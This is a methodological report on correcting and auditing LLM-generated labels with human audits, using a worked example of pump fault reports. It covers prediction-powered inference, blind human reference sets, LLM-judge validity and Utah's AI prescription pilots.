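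An audit of 500 would contain on average 9.3 severe faults that the LLM missed and 22.7 minor faults that it overrated. The average difference is (9.3 − 22.7) / 500, or −2.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 2.7 = 9.3 percent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

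The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/N + V/n]

Here p is the share of reports that the model rates "high", N is the number of unaudited reports, n is the number of audited reports, and V is the variance of the differences. The first term is tiny because N is 9,500, and V in the second term is 0.063. Using the human labels alone would replace V with the variance of those labels, 0.085, and drop the first term. Adding the model's labels therefore reduces the margin only from 2.5 to 2.3 points. The differences vary nearly as much as the human ratings because the model is wrong on 6.4 percent of reports and only 9.3 percent are severe.

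When a model is bad enough, this correction gives a wider margin than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that reduces the model's influence:

estimate = human average in the audit + λ × (model's average elsewhere − model's average in the audit)

If the audit happens to contain too many high-rated reports, it probably contains too many severe faults as well, so the company should lower its estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, which lowers the estimate by one percentage point for each extra percentage point of high-rated reports. This overcorrects, because only 62 percent of high-rated reports describe severe faults, compared with 2 percent of low-rated ones. The best value of λ here is 0.57.

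Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. Applied to the manufacturer's 500 audited reports, they give:

| Method | Margin of error (points) | Random human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.9 | 375 |
| Human labels alone | 2.5 | 500 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 615 |
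| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 1.9 | 875 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the version with the best λ is always at least as precise as the original, and that the original is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the model is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 50 human labels per comparison. Uncorrected judge labels were sometimes so biased that the 90 percent confidence interval never contained the true win rate. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. Those from the version with the best λ were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, 50 human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

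### When model labels save a lot of human work

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for planning an audit. The share of human labels that the tuned method saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and model labels, if there are many more model labels than human ones. For yes-or-no ratings, the company can calculate this from the share of severe faults and the model's sensitivity and specificity:

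| LLM | Accuracy | Squared correlation | Margin with 500 audited reports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every fault "low" | 90.7% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 93.6% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 98.6% | 0.85 | 1.1 |

With the best of these LLMs, 500 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 2,600 human labels would alone. High accuracy isn't enough to achieve this, since the LLM that rates every fault "low" is over 90 percent accurate and doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

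### The limit on savings when a model scores another system

A company can also measure a new system's accuracy by having an LLM judge its answers and using a human audit to correct the result. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it scores, no unbiased correction based on a random audit can reduce the human labels needed by more than half, no matter how many model labels are added.

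To see why, suppose the judge and the system are each 99 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions and are never wrong on the same case. They disagree on 2 percent of cases, and the system is wrong in only half of those. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.495, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by just under half. If the judge and the system share half of their errors, the squared correlation falls to about 0.25, because the judge accepts half of the system's mistakes.

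The limit is a best case. The manufacturer's earlier LLM was 90 percent accurate and system B was 97 percent accurate, with independent errors, so using the earlier LLM to help measure system B's accuracy would save only about 17 percent of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can agree with the human labels on nearly every case without reducing the number of human labels needed, so a company can't use a high agreement rate to justify a smaller audit.

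They calculated the possible savings on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the savings reached half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer increased the savings slightly. The models are old, but the proof applies to any judge and system that meet its conditions, and also to any other cheap source of labels, such as crowd workers.

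A judge that is better than the system can save more human labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the most it can save rises from half of the human labels to three-quarters. A company can sometimes achieve this by giving the judge information that the system lacks, such as the repair record for a fault. The limit of one half matters most to developers of leading models, who have no better model to use as the judge.

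The same mathematics applies to counting severe faults. An LLM can save more than half of the human labels only if it is right more often than a model that rates every fault "low".

### Conclusions drawn from uncorrected labels

Errors in model labels can also make unrelated variables appear related. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether older pumps have more severe faults. It has 5,000 reports about old pumps and 5,000 about new ones, and the true share of severe faults is 9.3 percent in both groups. But reports about old pumps mention wear more often, which leads the LLM to overrate more of their minor faults. Its specificity is 93 percent for old pumps and 97 percent for new ones, so it rates 13.8 percent of faults in old pumps "high", compared with 10.2 percent in new ones. This false difference is highly statistically significant, and labeling more reports with the LLM would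 increase its significance.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such errors change the conclusions of social science research. They used 18 LLMs to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human and the model labels. Conclusions from model labels differed from those based on human labels about 31 percent of the time with the best models and about half the time with small models. Using model labels led to missing real effects more often than finding false ones. The risk of reaching a different conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humor to over 65 percent for some tasks involving political ideology.

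Some of these differences are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a small change in the labels can cause this. Near the threshold, the error rate approached 70 percent. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and better models made fewer errors. But high accuracy did not remove the risk, and careful prompting made almost no difference.

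A dishonest researcher could exploit this by trying several models and prompts and reporting only the combination that gives the desired result. For 94 percent of hypotheses with no real effect, at least one of the tested combinations produced a false effect. For 68 percent of those with a real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. The company in the example could do the same by accident if it kept changing the prompt until the results made sense.

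Design-based supervised learning corrects the labels before the analysis. Each unaudited report keeps the model's label. Each audited report gets an adjusted value:

adjusted value = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being audited

The manufacturer audits 1 report in 20. If the LLM rated an audited fault "low" (0) and the engineer rated it "high" (1), its adjusted value is 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. If the LLM rated it "high" and the engineer rated it "low", the adjusted value is 1 − 20 = −19. These values make no sense individually, but each audited report represents 20 reports, and the average adjusted value over all 10,000 reports is again about 9.3 percent. The company can use the adjusted values to compare old and new pumps, and the false difference will disappear on average.

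Correcting the estimate widens its margin of error. With 500 audited reports split between old and new pumps, the margin on the corrected difference would be about 4 percentage points, so the company would usually miss a real difference of 2 points. Baumann and colleagues also found that design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false positives to the intended level but made researchers miss real effects up to 60 percentage points more often. Using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

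*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports more favorable results. On four datasets of short texts, both design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference usually gave estimates closer to those from a full set of expert labels than a small expert sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning did better on average but was less consistent. Both studies can be right, because an estimate can be closer to the truth on average and still be too uncertain to reach statistical significance.

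A company needs these corrections even if its LLM has passed a test for replacing human annotators. A model that does as well as a typical annotator can still bias a total computed from its labels, so Calderon and colleagues treat replacing annotators and correcting estimates as separate questions.

### What happens when the audit is not random

All these methods depend on a random audit. Suppose the company selects 500 reports at random, but the engineers are busy and skip some of them. The estimated share of severe faults then depends on which ones they skip:

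| Reports the engineers skip | Human labels alone | Prediction-powered inference | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Half of the severe faults | 4.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Half of the reports the LLM got wrong | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The situation in the last row could realistically happen, because confusing reports are hard for both engineers and LLMs. In that case, both corrections give worse estimates than the human labels alone. The company can't detect the problem from the completed ratings, so it should require engineers to rate every selected report, and it should record how many go unrated.

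Song and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on house prices estimated from satellite images. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only the observed prices.

If the company knows why some cases were more likely to enter the audit, such as when it chose more reports from one plant, it can weight the audited cases accordingly, as in stratified sampling. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to audits whose mix of cases differs from the mix the company wants to describe.

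### What happens when the model or the cases change

An audit covers one model, with one prompt, on one set of cases. If the provider updates the LLM halfway through the year, an audit from January gives little evidence about the labels from December. The company should therefore record which version produced each label and audit each version separately.

New kinds of cases cause the same problem even if the model stays the same. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes clothes in photographs and is later given photographs rotated by 20 degrees. No number of human labels on upright photographs alone was enough to estimate its errors to the required precision, but labeling both kinds of photograph was enough. Similarly, if the manufacturer starts making a new pump, it will learn more from auditing 100 reports about that pump than from auditing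 another 1,000 about the old ones.

A model's error rates can also differ between groups of cases it already handles. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that allows for these differences, but the company still needs enough human labels in each group to estimate the error rates.

If the company also uses the 500 audited reports to tune the LLM's prompt, the LLM will probably make fewer mistakes on them than on the other 9,500, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and found that it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. To avoid this, the company needs to measure the LLM's errors on reports it didn't use for tuning, just as OpenAI's policy revisions need to be tested on new cases.

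### What happens when the human labels are wrong

The corrections estimate what the engineers would have said if they had rated every report. If the engineers overlook a fifth of the severe faults and never overrate a minor one, the corrected figure will settle at about 7.5 percent instead of 9.3, however many reports they audit. The margin of error doesn't include this error, because it covers only the chance variation from which reports are sampled.

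There may be no single correct figure for judgment calls. If the company assigns each audited report to one engineer at random, it estimates the average share of reports its engineers would rate "high". That is a sensible target if the company accepts their range of opinion as its standard, but the figure depends on which engineers take part.

Auditors may also share a model's mistakes. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) asked three LLMs to label people's occupations, ages and countries using only short texts that did not give this information, so the correct answer was always that the text did not say. GPT-5.6 Luna was 17 percentage points more likely to give the celebrity's occupation when the person had a famous name than when the name was invented. Almost all of these unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so a human auditor who recognized the name could easily make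 the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not show this effect as clearly.

Such texts are also rare, so a random audit might not include any. Wang and Song found the problem by writing texts for which they already knew the right answer. The manufacturer could also write reports that name a pump with a bad reputation but describe no fault, and check whether the LLM rates them "high". It should keep these test cases out of the audit sample, because deliberately chosen cases would distort its estimate of the overall error rate.

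## How to keep an independent human reference

An audit works only if the company can still get human ratings that its model has not influenced, and can tell them apart from its other labels. This takes routine work, though much less than rating every case by hand.

### Separate fields for different kinds of label

Separate fields prevent the inflated agreement that the manufacturer got by merging its engineers' and its LLM's ratings into one severity field. For one fault report, the database might hold:

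| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Blind human ratings | Engineer A: low. Engineer B: high ("sounds like a failing bearing"). Engineer C: low |
| Model label | Low, with the model version, prompt version and date |
| Ratings by people who had seen the model label | Engineer D: low |
| Final label | High, chosen by a senior engineer because of B's reason |
| Rules and evidence | Severity manual, version 4; technician's first note only |

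The company uses the final label to decide whether to send a mechanic. It should calculate the LLM's error rate from the blind ratings only, since D may have followed the LLM. New entries should never replace old ones. If nobody knows where an old label came from, the company should mark its source as "unknown" instead of "human".

Storing B's rating and reason beside the final label shows why a report counts as severe even though two of three engineers rated it "low". It also lets someone search for other reports of the same noise.

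The storage costs almost nothing, but writing reasons takes time. Blind raters don't know whether they are in the minority, so the company has to either ask all of them for a reason or ask the dissenters later, when they may have forgotten theirs. If a reason adds one minute to each rating, an audit of 500 reports takes about 8 hours longer. Dietz and colleagues recommend splitting complex labels into smaller steps and having both people and LLMs explain each step. They warn that an LLM's explanations may also be wrong.

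It is uncertain whether staff would use the stored reasons often enough to justify the extra hours.

### Judging before seeing the model's label

To protect the blind ratings from anchoring, the database should lock each engineer's answer before showing the LLM's rating. This adds little time where people already review the labels. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, LLM suggestions did not save annotators any time. Where blind answers would slow the work down, the manufacturer could require them for a random sample of reports and show the LLM's rating immediately for the rest.

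Dietz and colleagues propose planting some wrong labels among the suggestions that reviewers see, and rewarding reviewers who catch them. The share of planted errors caught helps estimate how many real errors reviewers missed, which can't be estimated from the number of corrections alone. If reviewers correct 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40 percent, along with 40 real ones, the labels probably contained about 100 real errors, of which 60 remain.

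The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Randomly changed ratings may look absurd and be easier to catch, in which case reviewers miss a larger share of the real errors than estimated. The company must also restore the original ratings before anyone acts on the changed ones, because a planted "low" could leave a dangerous pump running.

### A gold set that developers cannot see

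Developers who can see the gold set may tune their system to it, even unintentionally, and a published set may end up in an LLM's training data. Dietz and colleagues therefore recommend that a trusted body keep some test cases hidden. In a company, a quality team could hold these cases, run the tests, and give developers only the scores.

Even scores reveal information about the hidden reports if developers can test as many prompts as they like. Suppose they test 20 prompts on the same 200 hidden reports, and each prompt is really 90 percent accurate. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will appear about 94 percent accurate by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. The quality team should still test the winning prompt on reports it has not used before.

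The gold set also needs new cases. The team could replace 50 of the 200 reports every three months and have three engineers rate each new one blind, which would take 12.5 hours of engineers' time at five minutes per rating. The team could then use the reports that stay in the set to check whether the LLM has changed, and the new ones to check whether it can handle current faults.

Dietz and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can guess the hidden material by having an LLM predict it, then using the prediction instead of the real material to score the systems. If the systems' ranking hardly changes, the hidden material offers little protection.

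### Dietz's four conditions

A company that uses an LLM to judge other systems has to protect the judging process as well as the gold set. Dietz's four conditions for valid LLM judging would apply to the manufacturer like this:

| Condition | What the manufacturer would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is independent of the systems it scores | Reserve one family of models for judging | A supplier builds a related model into its product |
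| The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect | Ask whether a report describes a leak near electrical parts | The questions leave out something an engineer would notice |
| The evaluation includes human-made material that a model cannot guess | Have engineers write the questions before an LLM suggests any | Better models learn to guess the questions |
| People keep checking the judge on current systems | Relabel new cases for every evaluation | The company relies on an old check |

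The manufacturer controls its questions, human-made material and checks, but it can't guarantee independence because other companies decide what goes into their own systems. Dietz therefore treats a judge's agreement with people as valid only for the data, human labels and kinds of system in the original comparison, and calls scores beyond these "extrapolations".

LLM judges rate Valence's AI coaching system for workplace problems more highly than people do. Dietz and colleagues report that Valence uses separate LLMs for coaching and scoring and calibrates the scores against human labels. They also suggest taking a majority vote of several models, excluding any related to the system being scored.

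A company that uses separate models for the two jobs can use its best model for only one of them. It still needs human labels, because even unrelated models share many errors.

### When people write the criteria

Dietz argues that unaided blind labeling has problems of its own. Experts get tired, change their standards as they work, and struggle to express a complex judgment as a single score. Dietz's prototype therefore has people decide what matters and an LLM look for it:

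1. Experts read several systems' answers in random order, without the systems' names, and highlight important passages or write notes.
2. They mark each piece of information as essential, desirable or something to avoid.
3. An LLM turns each note into a question in a standard format, which the experts can edit.
4. The LLM checks every answer against the questions, quotes the matching text and grades how well it matches.
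5. The experts look at the matches, reword questions that are too broad or too narrow, and check whether the resulting ranking of systems makes sense.

The LLM should not add its own criteria. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Dietz's guide for developers from the University of New Hampshire, describes human-written criteria as an effective safeguard only if no AI generated them.

The manufacturer's engineers could write the question "Does the report describe a leak near electrical parts?" and decide to rate a fault as severe if the answer is yes. The LLM would then answer it for all 10,000 reports, and anyone who disputed a rating could see which answer caused it.

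The LLM's judgment still affects the result. Experts who start from the systems' answers may overlook something that every system left out. An LLM can also change a criterion by rewording it. In Dietz's example, an expert noted a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The LLM used the note and a passage the expert had highlighted to write a question about both crime and law-enforcement challenges in Mexico. An answer that covered only crime might now get a lower grade.

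Matching can also be a judgment call. If a technician wrote "some fluid by the panel", the LLM has to decide whether that is a leak near electrical parts. Errors can also add up. If a rating depends on five answers, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all five will be right only about 77 percent of the time. Experts may also reword or drop criteria that the LLM applies badly, even if those criteria matter.

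To catch these problems, the manufacturer could have engineers answer the same questions blind on a random sample of reports and give each report an overall severity rating. If the answer to every question about a report is "no" but the engineers rate the fault as severe, a criterion is probably missing. Dietz's guide says it is still an open question how to get experts to take real responsibility for the criteria without making the work too boring or expensive.

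### When the model, prompt or policy changes

If the manufacturer changes its model or prompt, the engineers' blind ratings are still valid, so it can test the new version on the gold set and then audit a random sample of the new labels. If it changes the severity manual, the ratings may be out of date, and the engineers have to relabel the gold set before anyone can test the LLM. Dietz and colleagues point out that providers may also update or retire a model without notice. The manufacturer can detect such a change by running the LLM on a fixed set of reports every day, as Bing does with search queries.

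Relabeling is the largest regular expense, and researchers have looked for ways to reduce it. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) use an LLM's predictions to choose which documents people should label, then use those labels to correct the LLM's remaining predictions. They report that this worked better than existing methods at almost any budget. The method selects documents for their expected usefulness, so the manufacturer would still need a random sample to measure the errors in the corrected labels.

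### Who can suspend the model's labels

Checks are of little use if nobody has to act on the results. The manufacturer should name one person who can stop the use of the LLM's labels as the reference, and agree in advance which results would require stopping. That person should not also be responsible for the savings the LLM brings.

Utah has a similar arrangement for companies that test AI in medicine. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may propose safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them. A company that misses a benchmark can't move on to lighter supervision, and the office can end a pilot at any time.

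An organization that can suspend a pilot still has to decide when to do so. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The board is only advisory, so it could not suspend the pilot itself.

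The manufacturer also needs a way to keep rating reports while the LLM is suspended. At five minutes each, 10,000 ratings take about 830 hours, or 16 hours a week if the reports arrive over a year. If no engineers have the time or recent practice, the person in charge will be under great pressure to keep using the LLM.

### When the model may be better than the experts

The strongest objection to a human reference is that the experts may be less accurate than the model. Suppose the LLM is right on 97 percent of the 10,000 reports, the engineers are right on 90 percent, and their errors are independent. The two would disagree on 1,240 reports. If the company treated the engineers' ratings as correct, it would conclude that the LLM had made 1,240 errors, when it had made 300.

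The manufacturer could look for a better reference than the engineers' first ratings:

| Reference | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication with more evidence, such as a mechanic's findings | The evidence shows something that neither the engineer nor the LLM knew | It may exist only for faults rated "high" |
| Later outcomes | The rating did not affect what happened | They arrive late, and repairs or treatment change them |
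| The affected person's own judgment | The question concerns that person's needs or experience | The person may not know the rules or the risks, and many people never respond |
| Review of disagreements without revealing who gave which rating | The company wants to know whether the model or the expert is better | It cannot find errors that both made |

Reviewing only disagreements gives a misleading estimate of the LLM's accuracy, but it can show whether the LLM or the experts are more accurate. With only two possible ratings, the LLM and the experts are both right or both wrong whenever they agree, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Here, the LLM is right on 970 of the disagreements and the engineers on 270, which puts the LLM ahead by 700 reports, or 7 percentage points. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of the disagreements would side with the LLM on about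 97 of 124.

The reviewer needs better evidence or judgment than the engineers, but doesn't have to be perfect. One who picked the right answer 80 percent of the time would side with the LLM on about 83 of the 124. A reviewer trained in the same habits as the engineers might favor their mistakes. The company should present the reasons for both ratings in the same format and in random order, since an LLM's writing style could reveal the source.

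Sometimes none of these references is good enough. Suppose a model and a platform's senior moderators disagree about whether an ironic post is harassment. No outside evidence is likely to settle this, and another reviewer would only add another reading. If the platform has given its senior moderators the final say, the model can't be more accurate than their considered decision, though it may predict that decision better than a hurried colleague would. If the platform hasn't decided who has the final say, it should report how often the model and the moderators disagree, without counting the disagreements as errors by either.

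A question may also have a right answer that no available expert can recognize. Dietz acknowledges that people find it increasingly difficult to write evaluation material that "outsmarts" an LLM. A company whose experts can't recognize the right answer can still use cases with known answers to test for particular mistakes, but it can't infer from them how accurate the model is on other cases.

### Utah's acne pilot

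In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues patients' first prescriptions for acne. Patients must be adults, and the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how physicians check the prescriptions:

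| Stage | Patients | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives different details, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

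If the physicians in the first stage see the AI's prescription before deciding on their own, their judgments are not independent of the AI, even if they are independent of each other. The agreement rate would then show how often physicians accept the AI's choice, not how often they would have made the same choice themselves. Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, so the target is slightly below the rate the company already reports.

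A hundred patients are too few for a precise test. An AI whose prescriptions physicians accept 92 percent of the time would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 percent on the first 100. By the rule of three, no serious adverse events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6 percent.

In the third stage, a wrong prescription that causes no escalation or reported side effect has only a 10 percent chance of being in the sample:

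| Such errors in a month | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 29 | 95% |

If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, nearly 3 percent would have to be wrong before the sample was almost certain to include an error, and the physician would still have to notice it. Weekly sampling could reveal a problem sooner, but physicians would not find more errors unless they reviewed more cases in total.

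Patients provide another check. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and go to a clinician if they don't improve. This could catch many ineffective treatments, but not when patients stop using the app. For low-risk creams, the combined checks may be enough to find common mistakes, but they could easily miss a rare one, such as treating another skin condition as acne.

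Doctronic's results show why the state should look closely at how a company calculates agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the others, 97 percent of all the renewals had approval from at least one physician. This is discrepant analysis again, because the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91 percent and rejected one in 20, they would have approved about 92 percent of all the renewals.

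The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that an independent evaluation has begun. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows state-vetted auditors to use de-identified patient data. The auditors could ask dermatologists to choose treatments for a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's prescriptions, and to examine some of those patients in person to check for anything the photographs didn't show.
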